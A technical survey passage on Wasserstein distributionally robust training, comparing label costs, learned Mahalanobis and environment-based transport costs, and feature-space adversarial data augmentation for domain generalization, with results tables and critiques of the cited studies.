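A finite label cost allows wrong labels and changes in how common each class is, both of which an infinite cost rules out. At most ρ/κ of the probability can change label. But neither of these shifts specifically breaks the link between the background and the label.

The earlier example makes this clear. The core feature always agrees with the label, the shortcut agrees 95% of the time, and ρ = 0.1. The last two columns give the worst-case accuracy of a classifier that uses only one of the features:

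| Cost of reversing the core feature | Cost of reversing the shortcut | Label cost | Core classifier | Shortcut classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Infinite | 90% | 94.9% |
| 100 | 1 | Infinite | 99.9% | 85% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 80% | 75% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 80% | 75% |

With a label cost of 0.5, flipping a label is the lowest-cost way to make either classifier err. The adversary flips 20% of the labels, so both classifiers lose 20 points and the core classifier keeps its 5-point lead from the training data. A low label cost therefore removes both the harm of a badly chosen input cost and the benefit of a well-chosen one. The core classifier's lead can widen only if the input cost is high for changing the core feature and low for changing the shortcut, and the label cost is high enough that label flips do not use up the budget.

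A finite label cost gives the adversary another way to reach the missing images. Starting from a landbird on land, the adversary could replace the bird and change the label, producing a correctly labelled waterbird on land. With the costs in the third row, this costs 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Changing only the label costs 0.5 and fools the shortcut classifier just as well, so the adversary has no reason to replace the bird as well. A cost could forbid label changes unless the bird changes too, but defining it would require knowing which part of the image is the bird.

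## Weighted costs learned from data or outside knowledge

A weighted transport cost can be high for changes to the core feature and low for changes to the shortcut, but setting the weights this way requires information about which feature is which. Researchers have taken the weights from class labels, several training environments, earlier models and records of past shifts. Labels from a single environment are not enough, because core features and shortcuts both predict the label there. The other sources can work if the shortcut varies between environments, or if the earlier model does not depend on the shortcut. Most of the evidence comes from linear models on synthetic or tabular data.

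### Mahalanobis costs

The weighted costs so far had one price a_i for each feature. A Mahalanobis cost also prices combinations of features, using a symmetric matrix Λ:

c = δᵀΛδ = Σ_i Σ_j Λ_ij δ_i δ_j

The diagonal entries of Λ are the weights a_i, and the other entries determine whether moving two features together costs more or less than moving them separately. Suppose both diagonal entries are 1 and the off-diagonal entry is 0.9. Raising both features by 1 then costs 1 + 1 + 1.8 = 3.8, but raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 costs 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2. Λ must be positive semidefinite, which means no change has a negative cost.

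Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2017) prove in *Data-Driven Optimal Transport Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the penalty on a linear model's weights w keeps its earlier form, with √(wᵀΛ⁻¹w) in place of √(Σ w_i²/a_i). Weights along directions with a low transport cost still get a large penalty.

A Mahalanobis cost is also squared Euclidean distance after a linear change of coordinates. If Λ is diagonal, the change multiplies feature i by √a_i, where a_i is the feature's weight. The cost therefore depends on the units of measurement. For example, recording a length in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its effective weight by 10,000. Standardizing the features so that each has the same spread likewise amounts to choosing a weighted cost for the original data. Only the ratios between weights matter, because multiplying every weight and the radius by the same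 number leaves the Wasserstein ball unchanged.

### Weights from class labels

Blanchet and colleagues choose Λ with metric learning, a set of methods for finding a distance under which similar examples are close together. They call two nearby examples similar if they have the same label, and they call examples with different labels dissimilar. They then solve

minimize over Λ the sum of δᵀΛδ over similar pairs, subject to a sum of at least 1 over dissimilar pairs.

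The constant 1 only sets the scale. The solution assigns a high cost to changes that separate the classes and a low cost to changes that are common within a class. For instance, if the label depends only on the first of two features, changing the first has a high cost and changing the second has a low cost. Changing the label has infinite cost.

They tested this cost with logistic regression on six small datasets from the public UCI repository, using 20 to 150 training examples and 200 random splits of each dataset. The learned cost gave a lower test loss than logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty on all six. Accuracy rose by 2.5 to 8.7 points on four datasets and fell by 1.1 and 0.3 points on the other two. On the dataset with the largest gain, the learned cost scored 73.3% and the ℓ1 version 64.6%, but regression with no penalty scored 70.1%, so the gain partly reflects a weak baseline.

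The comparison also changes both the weights and the norm, because an ℓ1 penalty corresponds to an ℓ∞ transport cost. The gains could therefore come from the learned weights or from the new norm. The test examples came from the same source as the training examples, so the results show better learning from small samples but do not measure robustness to distribution shift.

### Why one environment is not enough

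Suppose two detectors score each bird photograph +1 or −1. One uses the bill and matches the label 90% of the time. The other detects water and matches the label 95% of the time, as in the Waterbirds dataset. Their errors are independent within each class.

If every same-label pair counts as similar and every other pair as dissimilar, the optimization problem above has an exact solution. The resulting cost depends only on changes in one combined score, in which each detector's weight is the difference between its two class averages divided by its variance within a class. The weights are 1.6/0.36 ≈ 4.4 for the bill detector and 1.8/0.19 ≈ 9.5 for the water detector. Reversing the water detector therefore costs about 4.5 times as much as reversing the bill detector, when reversing the bill detector should cost more.

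This combined score is the standard linear discriminant, a classifier that needs no robust training. Any change that leaves the score the same has zero transport cost, so a linear model with a finite penalty must have weights proportional to the discriminant's. The penalty formula requires adding a small cost in every direction, which weakens this effect but does not reverse it. The learned cost therefore protects the same combination of features that an ordinary classifier would already use.

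Using only nearby pairs, as Blanchet and colleagues do, changes the numbers but cannot fix the problem. A second task, in which the label depends on the habitat and the bill is the shortcut, could have exactly the same detector scores and labels. Any method that uses only those scores and labels must return the same weights for both tasks, so the weights must be wrong for at least one of them.

A follow-up paper, *Doubly Robust Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Blanchet, Kang and colleagues, 2017), allows for errors in the comparisons used to learn Λ. One version uses triplets in which example i should be closer to j than to k. A triplet's loss is max(0, d²(i, j) − d²(i, k) + 1), where d² is the Mahalanobis cost. If only 90% of the triplets are trustworthy, the method minimizes the largest total loss of any 90% of them. It does this by repeatedly selecting the 90% with the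 highest losses and adjusting Λ to reduce them.

This limits the loss on the correct triplets without identifying the wrong ones, which may well be among those with the highest losses. A shortcut causes a different problem, because the comparisons it affects are correct. Two waterbirds photographed on water do belong to the same class, even if the learned distance puts them close together because of the water.

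### Weights from several environments

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Adversarial Learning under Distributional Shifts*, get the missing information from several environments. They assume that the features divide into a stable set S and an unstable set V, with

average of Y given S and V = average of Y given S alone,

where Y is the target and the right-hand side is the same in every environment. Once the stable features are known, the unstable ones should add nothing to the prediction. For bird photographs, this means that the background gives no further information about the species once the bird is fully described.

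Their cost has a separate price for each feature. Every price is at least 1, and the lowest is exactly 1. The model's parameters minimize the worst-case loss in the resulting Wasserstein ball, while the prices minimize

mean loss across environments + α × (highest environment loss − lowest environment loss).

α sets how much the gap between environments matters. Suppose the water detector is right 95% of the time in one environment and 88% in another, while the bill detector is right 90% of the time in both. A classifier that uses only the water has a mean error of 8.5% and a gap of 7 points, while one that uses only the bill has a mean error of 10% and no gap. The water classifier scores better when α = 0, but the bill classifier scores better when α = 1, because adding the gap to the mean error gives 15.5 for water and 10 for the bill.

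If the water detector is right 95% of the time in both environments, neither classifier has a gap and the water classifier is preferred for every α. The environments therefore have to differ in how well the shortcut works, although nobody has to name the shortcut.

Label noise can also cause a gap. If 10% of the labels in the second environment are flipped at random, the bill classifier's measured error there rises from 10% to 18%. The objective then penalizes a feature that is as reliable as before.

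Training alternates between two updates:

1. With the prices fixed, update the model with the usual training loop.
2. Estimate how each price affects the environment objective, and adjust the prices to lower it. Then restore the rule that the lowest price is 1.

The second update depends on how a feature's weight in the transport cost affects the model's loss in each environment. A higher weight makes the feature move less in the altered examples, which changes the parameters the model learns and therefore its loss. Liu and colleagues approximate the derivatives of these steps during training. *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning* (Wu, Ning and Shi, 2025) uses a similar two-level scheme for controllers, guided by the control cost of running the system from many starting states.

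Liu and colleagues prove that their weighted ball is smaller than the unweighted ball of the same radius. At that radius, the weights remove shifts in the stable features and add no new shifts. Training can therefore use a larger radius, which includes larger changes in the unstable features, without making the core feature useless.

### Results on synthetic and real environments

Liu and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training, standard Wasserstein training and invariant risk minimization. Invariant risk minimization also uses environments, and it penalizes a model if rescaling its output would lower the loss in any one of them.

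The table gives prediction errors for linear regression in three synthetic tests. In the first, 95% of the 2,000 training examples come from an environment with a strong positive link between the shortcut and the target, and the rest from one with a weaker, negative link. The spread is the standard deviation of the error across ten test environments, whose links range from strongly negative to strongly positive. In the other two tests, the target generates the shortcuts, and the figures run from the first training environment to the last test environment, where the shortcuts are least reliable.

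| Method | Varying link: mean error | Varying link: spread | Five stable features, five shortcuts | Nine stable features, one shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.572 | 0.140 | 0.281 → 0.824 | 0.272 → 0.580 |
| Standard Wasserstein | 0.532 | 0.112 | 0.282 → 1.165 | 0.300 → 0.596 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 0.477 | 0.015 | 0.287 → 0.504 | 0.306 → 0.394 |
| Stable adversarial learning | 0.452 | 0.017 | 0.324 → 0.458 | 0.290 → 0.294 |

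Standard Wasserstein training does slightly better than ordinary training in the first test but worse in the other two. Liu and colleagues attribute this to an oversized ball, which makes the model too conservative. In a smaller example with one stable feature and one shortcut, increasing the radius shrank both coefficients, whereas stable adversarial learning mainly shrank the shortcut's. With five shortcuts, there may be a second reason. Moayeri and colleagues found that, in linear regression, training against an ℓ2 adversary favors models that spread their weight over many features, including shortcuts.

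Invariant risk minimization is the more informative comparison, because ordinary and standard Wasserstein training ignore which environment each example came from. The advantage of a learned transport cost is smaller here, 0.452 against 0.477 in the first test, with about the same spread. The advantage is clearest in the test with a single shortcut, where the error hardly changes between environments.

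The stability assumption does not strictly hold in the last two tests, because the target generates the shortcuts. The shortcuts therefore carry information about random noise in the target that the stable features lack. The method still performed well, so it can tolerate at least this violation. It gave up some accuracy in familiar conditions, with the highest error of the four methods in the first environment of the test with five shortcuts.

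Two tests on real tabular data gave a similar pattern. Liu and colleagues trained house-price models on houses in King County, in the United States, built between 1900 and 1919, then tested them on houses built up to 2015. Their method had the lowest average error, and its error varied least across building periods, but it did slightly worse than two other methods on the oldest houses. In an income-prediction task, it made the fewest errors in almost all of the ten demographic environments.

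The evidence for images is much weaker. Liu and colleagues coloured MNIST digits red or green so that colour predicted a binary label in training and the opposite label in testing. They used 20,000 images from one environment and 500 from another, and flipped 20% of the labels at random. Stable adversarial learning reached 57% accuracy, compared with 51% for invariant risk minimization, 48% for standard Wasserstein training and 8.5% for ordinary training. Random guessing would score 50%, and a model that recognized every digit correctly would score about 80%.

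For the two Wasserstein methods, a convolutional network first turned each image into 128 features, and the transport cost applied to those features. Using one cost weight per feature works only if some features mainly carry colour and others mainly carry shape. If every feature mixes the two, no set of weights can give colour changes a low transport cost and shape changes a high one. Liu and colleagues left learning the features and cost weights together to future work.

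### Costs from an earlier model

An earlier model can take the place of environments. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, start from the coefficients θ of a linear model trained on related data. They add a charge for changing that model's prediction:

c = ‖δ‖² + λ(θ·δ)²

Choosing a larger λ means trusting the earlier model more. If θ has length 1, the transport cost per squared unit of distance is 1 + λ along θ and 1 in any perpendicular direction. With infinite λ, the adversary can change an input only in ways that leave the earlier model's prediction unchanged.

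For linear regression with infinite λ, the penalty is √ρ times the distance from the new weights to the nearest multiple of θ. Training therefore shrinks the weights towards the line through zero and θ, rather than towards zero as in standard Wasserstein training. The multiple can have any size or sign, so the earlier model's coefficients need to be in the right proportions, but their overall scale or sign can be wrong.

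In one simulation, the researchers trained logistic classifiers on 150 features, 100 of them irrelevant. They first estimated θ from 800 examples of a related task, and varied the correlation between the true coefficients of the two tasks. The table gives test accuracy in percent with infinite λ:

| Training examples | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.95 | Standard Wasserstein, no earlier model |
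|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58.7 | 64.7 | 71.4 | 81.7 | 56.5 |
| 50 | 58.6 | 64.7 | 71.3 | 82.3 | 61.9 |
| 80 | 58.3 | 64.6 | 71.3 | 82.3 | 65.4 |

Even a poor earlier model helps when there are 20 examples, but with 80, an earlier model with a correlation of 0.3 lowers performance by 7 points. Wang and colleagues report that their method significantly outperforms standard training. They also say that the free choice of sign can prevent harm from a bad earlier model, but the lower left of the table contradicts this.

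With an earlier model, accuracy at each correlation barely changes as the training set grows, which suggests that the classifier keeps following θ even when the new data could correct it. This is hard to avoid with infinite λ, because a small radius leaves 150 coefficients almost unpenalized with only 80 examples to fit them, and a large radius forces the weights onto the line through θ. A finite λ also allows some shrinkage towards zero, but the simulation did not include this case.

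They did test finite λ for linear regression with 100 features, where it performed almost the same as infinite λ. With 50 examples and a correlation of 0.3, R² (the share of the target's variation that a model predicts) was 0.583 with finite λ, 0.585 with infinite λ and 0.108 with standard Wasserstein training. With 90 examples, the figures were 0.804, 0.806 and 0.758, so the weak earlier model still did no harm in this test.

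*Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization* (READ), by Wang and colleagues, extends the cost to several trusted directions. Together these form a representation, a short summary of the input that should contain most of what predicts the target. Each direction has its own λ, chosen by cross-validation on examples held out from training, so directions that do not help can get a λ near zero.

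In simulations with many uninformative directions, READ's error stayed stable as the number of source models grew from 15 to 45. Its average error on future populations with different coefficients was 25.7% lower than that of standard Wasserstein training and 16.0% lower than that of the best competing method.

The theory for such populations assumes that the true coefficients stay nearly fixed within the representation and change mainly in directions outside it. Under this assumption, READ's confidence region, a set of plausible coefficients, is more likely than the standard region to contain the true coefficients of a future population. This advantage can remain when the representation is estimated with error, but only if the angle between the estimated and true directions is small enough.

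One experiment with little training data used READ to predict the levels of nine proteins in human bone-marrow cells from the activity of 400 genes. The trusted directions came from four batches of 2,500 to 3,000 cells, and the training and validation data came from 360 cells in another batch. READ raised R² by more than 0.1 over standard Wasserstein training for more than half of the proteins. The test cells came from the same batch as the training cells, so this result, like the UCI ones, concerns small samples.

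Neither method checks whether the trusted direction contains a shortcut. Suppose the earlier model has weights of 1 on the core feature and 2 on the shortcut, because it was trained on photographs with the usual link between bird and background. With infinite λ, the adversary can lower the shortcut by 1 only if it also raises the core feature by 2. A new model with the same weights then has no penalty at any radius, even though it fails when that link reverses.

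Cross-validation would not detect this if the held-out photographs had the same link, because the shortcut would improve predictions there too. The earlier model has to come from data in which the shortcut does not work, or works differently. Liu and colleagues' environments have to meet the same requirement, but here someone has to judge in advance whether the earlier model meets it.

### Making known shifts cheap

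The opposite approach is to lower the cost of changes that are known to occur. Naumann, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Modeling of Distribution Shifts via Displacement-Reshaped Optimal Transport*, use a few examples observed both before and after a shift. Each pair gives a displacement δ. They average the products δδᵀ into a matrix Σ and set the cost to

c = δᵀ(I + ηΣ)⁻¹δ

where I is the identity matrix and η sets the strength of the effect. Directions in which examples have moved a long way become cheap, and directions with no recorded movement keep their usual price.

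In the two-feature example, reversing the shortcut took a change of 4, which cost 16 against a budget of 1. Suppose one recorded displacement shows exactly this change. With η = 1, the weight on the shortcut falls from 1 to 1/17, while the weight on the core feature stays at 1. Reversing the shortcut then costs 16/17 ≈ 0.94, so one well-chosen pair is enough to bring this large change within the adversary's budget.

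Naumann and colleagues use the cost to match the points of one known distribution to those of another, not for Wasserstein robust training. In one application, they move labelled examples onto a new, unlabelled distribution and train a classifier there, which requires data from the new setting. Their experiments measure how accurately the method matches points, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the cost would work in robust training.

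On household sensor readings taken an hour apart, using five known pairs reduced the average matching error from 0.25 to 0.06. On readings six hours apart, it reduced the error from 1.82 to 1.26. When the researchers paired the same before and after points at random, the six-hour error rose to 1.98, so misleading displacements gave worse matches than using no known pairs.

A test with two interlocking crescents of points shows the limits of a single matrix. When the crescents rotate by 50 degrees, points in different places move in different directions. The average matching error was 0.69 with Euclidean distance and 0.51 with the matrix cost. It fell to 0.06 when the researchers computed the displacements in a nonlinear feature space, but with false pairs the error in that space was 1.04. Changing the background of a photograph also changes the pixels differently in each image, so pairs of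 photographs showing the same bird on two backgrounds would probably need a nonlinear space too.

Fairness research has used low-cost directions in robust training itself. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2020) developed sensitive subspace robustness, which trains a model to treat two people alike if they differ only in a protected attribute such as gender or race. Its transport cost is a fairness metric, which measures how different two people are for the purposes of the task. This cost is zero for movement along chosen "sensitive" directions, so the adversary can change the protected attribute freely. A linear model must then ignore those directions completely.

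The background of a photograph could serve as the protected attribute, but the sensitive direction has to be accurate. One way to find this direction is to train a linear classifier to predict the attribute and use its weights. In the Waterbirds dataset, the type of bird is correlated with the background, so a classifier trained to predict the background may also put some weight on the bird.

Suppose the estimated direction is 0.3 for the core feature and 1 for the shortcut, although the true direction is 0 and 1. A model that ignores the estimated direction must satisfy 0.3w_1 + w_2 = 0, so w_2 = −0.3w_1, and it still uses the background but with the opposite sign. We could avoid this error by estimating the direction from photographs in which birds and backgrounds are unrelated, or by comparing photographs that differ only in their backgrounds.

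## Feature-space costs and generalization to new domains

A feature-space cost compares two images by an encoder's outputs instead of their pixels, so it does not need a fixed weight for each pixel. Networks trained with such a cost have been more accurate than ordinary ones on images in unfamiliar styles. However, most of the gain seems to come from training on altered images, and little from the cost itself. Random edits to the training images now usually work better than training with a feature-space cost.

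### Distance in the last hidden layer

In *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018) aimed to train a network on one domain and use it on others. A domain is a collection of images with a common style or origin, such as scanned handwriting or photographs of house numbers. They assumed that no images from the new domains were available during training, so they used an adversary to generate substitutes.

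Their transport cost is

c = ½‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² if the label stays the same, and infinite if it changes

where g(x) is the output of the last hidden layer, the features from which the network computes its class scores. They call this the "semantic space", because earlier work suggested that distances between learned features usually correspond to differences in what images show.

The colour shift in the earlier CIFAR-10 example has an ℓ2 length of 16, so its pixel-space cost, half the squared distance, is 128. If the shift moves an image's features only from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1), its feature-space cost is 0.005. Turning a handwritten 3 into an 8 changes fewer pixels, but if it moves the features from (2, 1) to (0, 3), its feature-space cost is ½ × (4 + 4) = 4. With such an encoder, recolouring an image would have a much lower transport cost than changing the digit.

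Training repeats three steps for K rounds:

1. Train the network briefly on the current dataset.
2. Draw a sample as large as the original dataset, and alter each image by gradient ascent on its loss minus γ times the cost.
3. Add the altered images to the dataset with their old labels.

The network then continues training on everything collected. In each round, the cost is measured from the starting image, which may come from an earlier round, so an image can drift further over several rounds than in one.

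Sinha and colleagues use each altered image for a single update, whereas Volpi and colleagues keep it in the dataset, even though the encoder used to compute its transport cost keeps changing. Volpi and colleagues also update the network with the gradient of the ordinary loss alone, omitting the term that would push the encoder to increase the transport cost of the alterations.

### Two descriptions of the adversary

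The first description concerns where the altered image ends up in feature space. With a single feature, suppose the loss has slope 1 and curvature 2 at the original image, and γ = 4. The adversary's best move is 1/(4 − 2) = 0.5, twice as far as it would go if the loss were a straight line. With many features, the move is approximately

(γI − H)⁻¹∇ℓ

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, H is its matrix of second derivatives, and I is the identity matrix. Volpi and colleagues call this a regularized Newton step, after Newton's method, which uses curvature to decide how far to move. The penalty γ keeps the step from becoming too long.

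The second description concerns the effect on training. The network's final layer has a weight vector θ_j for each class, and the network gives class j the probability p_j. If y is the correct class, then

robust surrogate loss ≈ loss + (1/2γ) × ‖θ_y − Σ p_j θ_j‖²

(Their theorem has 1/γ, but the proof gives 1/2γ.) The sum is an average of the class vectors, weighted by the network's predictions. This penalty pulls that average towards the vector of the correct class, whereas ridge regularization, a standard penalty on large weights, pulls all the weights towards zero.

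For example, two classes might have weight vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with γ = 10. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6, the probability-weighted average of the vectors is 0.8 away from the correct one, and the penalty is 0.032. At a probability of 0.99, the penalty is 0.00002. This is the gradient penalty from the earlier sections, measured in features, and it also shrinks when the network is confident.

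The theorem requires γ to exceed a bound that grows with the lengths of the class vectors. For ten classes whose vectors all have length w, the bound is 20w². Volpi and colleagues often use γ = 1, which satisfies the condition only if w is below about 0.22.

Both results also assume that every possible feature vector is the output for some input. Real images violate this assumption because pixel values have a fixed range, and a continuous network with bounded inputs has bounded outputs. An adversary limited to real images can therefore gain less than the formula predicts. The training procedure does not need the assumption, because it changes pixels and then computes their features.

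Another limitation is that the loss and the transport cost both depend on an image only through its last-layer features. They determine which features the altered image should have, but not which image should produce them. If a new background and a faint pattern of noise lead to the same features, the objective has the same value for both. Gradient ascent starts at the original image and takes only a few steps, so it may well reach the noise first.

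### Tests on digits

Volpi and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested it on four other digit datasets, averaging the results over at least ten runs. Besides SVHN's house numbers, they used MNIST-M, which places MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds, SYN, which contains computer-generated digits, and USPS, which contains handwritten digits from American mail. The table shows accuracy in percent after four rounds of altered images:

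| Training | SVHN | MNIST-M | SYN | USPS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.3 | 54.8 | 40.6 | 78.9 | 50.7 |
| Feature-space cost, γ = 0.000001 | 32.8 | 58.8 | 44.3 | 78.4 | 53.6 |
| Feature-space cost, γ = 1 | 33.5 | 58.4 | 44.1 | 76.8 | 53.2 |
| Feature-space cost, γ = 10,000 | 34.0 | 57.9 | 44.3 | 78.1 | 53.6 |

Training on altered images helped on the three datasets that look least like MNIST, but multiplying γ by ten billion left the average unchanged. With γ at 0.000001, a change of length 1,000 in the features has a penalty of only 0.5, so the cost has almost no effect and the number of ascent steps limits the changes instead. If the feature-space cost caused the improvement, removing nearly all of it should have changed the average.

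Volpi and colleagues also compared the feature-space cost with a pixel cost, using one round and γ = 10,000 for both. The feature-space version scored 30.0% on SVHN, 56.7% on MNIST-M and 42.2% on SYN, which is 1.6 to 1.9 points above ordinary training. They conclude from a bar chart that it generalized better than the pixel version, but they don't give the pixel version's scores.

This comparison is hard to interpret, partly because the same γ may allow stronger changes in one space than in the other. The search may also have failed in pixel space. With the step size of 1.0 listed for the digit experiments and half the squared pixel distance as the cost, each ascent step at γ = 10,000 would multiply the existing change by almost 10,000 and reverse its direction. The search would overshoot instead of settling at a maximum, unless the pixel version used a smaller step or another scale.

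On USPS, accuracy was lower than with ordinary training in all 44 combinations of γ and number of rounds, usually by 1 or 2 points. Volpi and colleagues attribute this to the close resemblance between USPS and MNIST, since their method prepares the network for more distant domains. Later tests did not reproduce the drop. When Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness*, accuracy on USPS rose slightly, from 79.9% to 80.4%.

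Since nobody knows how far a new domain will be from the training domain, Volpi and colleagues also trained seven networks with values of γ from 1 down to 0.000001. For each test image, they used the prediction of the most confident network. This improved accuracy in several of the tests, though not on USPS. Using seven networks also multiplies the compute and storage needed, and the most confident network can still be wrong.

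They also compared a single network trained with altered images to ADDA, a domain adaptation method that trains on unlabelled images from the new domain. ADDA was clearly better on USPS and slightly better on MNIST-M, but the single network did better on SYN, even though it had seen no SYN images.

### Tests on driving scenes

A second experiment used SYNTHIA, a set of computer-generated street scenes. The network had to assign every pixel to a class such as road or building, a task called semantic segmentation. The score is the mean intersection over union. For each class, it divides the number of pixels that both the prediction and the correct answer place in that class by the number that at least one of them places there, then averages over the classes.

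Volpi and colleagues trained each network on 900 images from one location in one condition, such as a highway at night. They tested it in two other locations under dawn, fog, night, spring and winter conditions. They used one round of altered images and set γ to 1.

All five networks trained on highway scenes improved on average. The one trained at night improved the most, from 13.1 to 21.8 percent. Volpi and colleagues suggest that the ordinary network had become strongly biased towards dark scenery. But for a network trained on a New York-like city in spring, the method lowered the average score from 20.2 to 17.9.

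The gains were much smaller in a later test. Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020), in *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, followed the same protocol for three of the highway conditions. The table gives the average scores over the ten test settings, with ordinary training first:

| Highway scenes used for training | Original experiment | Later experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn | 16.3 → 22.4 | 18.7 → 19.7 |
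| Fog | 15.0 → 19.7 | 27.2 → 28.5 |
| Spring | 16.0 → 23.3 | 35.0 → 36.9 |

In the later experiment, ordinarily trained networks did far better in fog and spring than the robust networks in the original experiment. Some of the original improvement may therefore have come from comparing against a poorly trained baseline. The method still helped in all three conditions, but by only 1 to 2 points.

### The reviewers' objections

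One of the three NeurIPS reviewers of *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2018) doubted that distances between features would be informative early in training, before the network had learned useful features.

The training schedule supports this objection. In the digit experiments, the network makes 100 updates with 32 images each before the first round of alterations, so it has drawn 3,200 images, fewer than a third of the 10,000 available. Even in the fourth round, it has made only 400 updates, whereas Qiao and colleagues trained their digit network for 10,000 updates. All the altered images therefore come from an encoder early in its training, although they remain in the dataset for the rest of training.

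Another reviewer asked what the feature-space cost added to a pixel cost and suggested testing different layers. The published paper compares the pixel cost only with a cost at the last hidden layer. Earlier layers keep more detail about colour and position, so using their features would give different costs for the same changes. A cost at an earlier layer could also distinguish between some pictures that have identical features at the last hidden layer.

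The same reviewer asked whether the method would still help a network that already had strong regularization. In the published experiments, it outperformed dropout, which switches off random units during training, and gave a further gain when combined with ridge regularization. The reviewer wrote that the authors' reply "partially mitigates" the concerns about regularization and general insight, but still leaned towards rejection. The third reviewer pointed to the loss on USPS and to the lack of MNIST results, which are needed to tell how much accuracy the method loses on familiar images.

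### Pushing the altered images further away

Qiao and colleagues argue that the feature-space cost keeps altered images too close to the originals to represent a new domain. Their method, M-ADA, adds a reward for images that look unlike the training data. The adversary maximizes

loss − α × ½‖z − z′‖² + β × reconstruction error

where z and z′ are the features of the original and altered images. The reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on MNIST rebuilds MNIST digits well and unfamiliar images badly. Rewarding its errors pushes an image away from the training domain, while the feature-space cost holds its features in place.

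In their theory, the adversary may choose any distribution that is close to the training data in feature space but at least a minimum distance away in pixel space. This set is not a Wasserstein ball, because it excludes the training distribution itself. The reconstruction error is an imperfect substitute for the theory's pixel distance, because it measures how unusual an image looks rather than how far it has moved from its starting point.

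M-ADA also changes how the network learns from the altered images. Each update takes a trial step on the original data, checks the result on the altered data, and then adjusts the network for both. Qiao and colleagues removed the components one at a time and measured average accuracy on the four digit datasets:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.29% |
| Original feature-space method | 54.62% |
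| M-ADA without the reconstruction reward | 55.43% |
| M-ADA without the trial step | 58.55% |
| M-ADA without the feature-space cost | 58.70% |
| Full M-ADA | 59.49% |

The reward for unusual images adds 4.1 points, while the feature-space cost adds 0.8. This agrees with the earlier finding that changing γ made almost no difference. Qiao and colleagues also found that the reward raised the Wasserstein distance between the original and altered data from 0.032 to 0.078.

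On the three driving tasks, M-ADA scored 22.3, 29.0 and 37.5, which is 0.5 to 2.7 points above the original method. The improvement was larger on corrupted CIFAR-10 images at the highest severity, where ordinary training scored 56.1%, the original method 58.3% and M-ADA 65.6%.

Peng, Qiao and Zhao (2021), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source*, studied the strength of the feature-space cost, α, more closely. Accuracy on the digits was highest at α = 1 and fell as α increased. They attribute the drop to altered examples staying too close to the originals.

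Another version omits the autoencoder. A small auxiliary network learns how much random noise to add to the features inside the main network, so the procedure no longer has to search for altered images. The procedure also blends original and altered features, and sometimes softens the label by giving part of its probability to other classes. None of the listed training steps computes a transport cost. As with a frozen encoder, the altered features may not correspond to any real image.

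This version raised average digit accuracy from 59.49% to 61.31% and cut training time by about 30%. Nearly all the improvement came from SYN, where accuracy rose from 48.95% to 57.14%. Accuracy fell by about half a point on MNIST-M and by 1.1 points on USPS. On the driving scenes, its average scores were 0.4 to 1.4 points higher than M-ADA's.

### Rewarding uncertainty

Zhao and colleagues keep the feature-space cost but give the adversary a different goal. In addition to raising the loss, it tries to make the network uncertain. It maximizes

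loss + β × entropy − γ × cost

where entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes. With two classes and β = 10, an image that leaves the network evenly divided scores 0.7 + 6.9 = 7.6 before the cost. An image that makes it 99% sure of the wrong class scores 4.6 + 0.6 = 5.2. The original method would prefer the second image, while this one prefers the first.

The argument comes from the information bottleneck theory, which treats learning as discarding the parts of an input that do not help prediction. Images that the network cannot compress well should represent larger shifts, and the entropy of the network's predictions is a lower bound on a measure of how hard an image is to compress. The change takes one line of code.

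In their digit experiments, average accuracy was 52.9% with ordinary training, 55.5% with the original method and 58.7% with the entropy term. They also used PACS, a dataset of seven kinds of object in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. When models were trained on three of these styles and tested on the fourth, average accuracy was 69.9% with the original method and 72.2% with the entropy term.

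The comparison on corrupted CIFAR-10 images included other ways of altering training data. Averaged over four types of network, the scores were:

| Training | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|
| Standard crops and flips | 71.0% |
| Per-example adversarial training | 72.8% |
| AutoAugment | 74.0% |
| Original feature-space method | 75.1% |
| Mixup | 76.5% |
| Feature-space method with entropy | 80.5% |

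AutoAugment searches for a good combination of standard image edits, and Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. Mixup did better than the original feature-space method, even though it doesn't use an adversary.

The gains depended on the type of corruption. For one of the networks, Zhao and colleagues report gains of about 25% on glass blur and three types of noise, but small losses on fog, brightness and contrast. M-ADA had a similar pattern. At the highest severity, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 60.6% on shot noise (random speckling), but fell from 36.9% to 29.7% on reduced contrast. Both methods therefore helped most against disturbances of fine detail, which pixel-norm training also covers. One would expect this if the altered images contained faint patterns more often than new scenery.

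### Comparison with random edits

RandAugment is a simpler alternative that applies random edits, such as rotations and colour changes, at a fixed strength. It uses no adversary or transport cost. *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (Heidari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the feature-space methods on three benchmarks. The digit networks train on MNIST, as before. The others train only on photographs and are tested on art, cartoons and sketches in PACS, or on paintings, clip art and drawings in DomainNet, which has 345 classes.

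| Training | Digits | PACS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original feature-space method | 54.6 | 37.8 | 24.3 |
| Feature-space method with entropy | 59.3 | 39.6 | 24.7 |
| M-ADA | 59.5 | not reported | not reported |
| RandAugment | 66.4 | 44.6 | 26.3 |
| AdvST | 80.1 | 64.1 | 27.1 |
| BiSDG | 82.7 | 65.3 | 28.3 |

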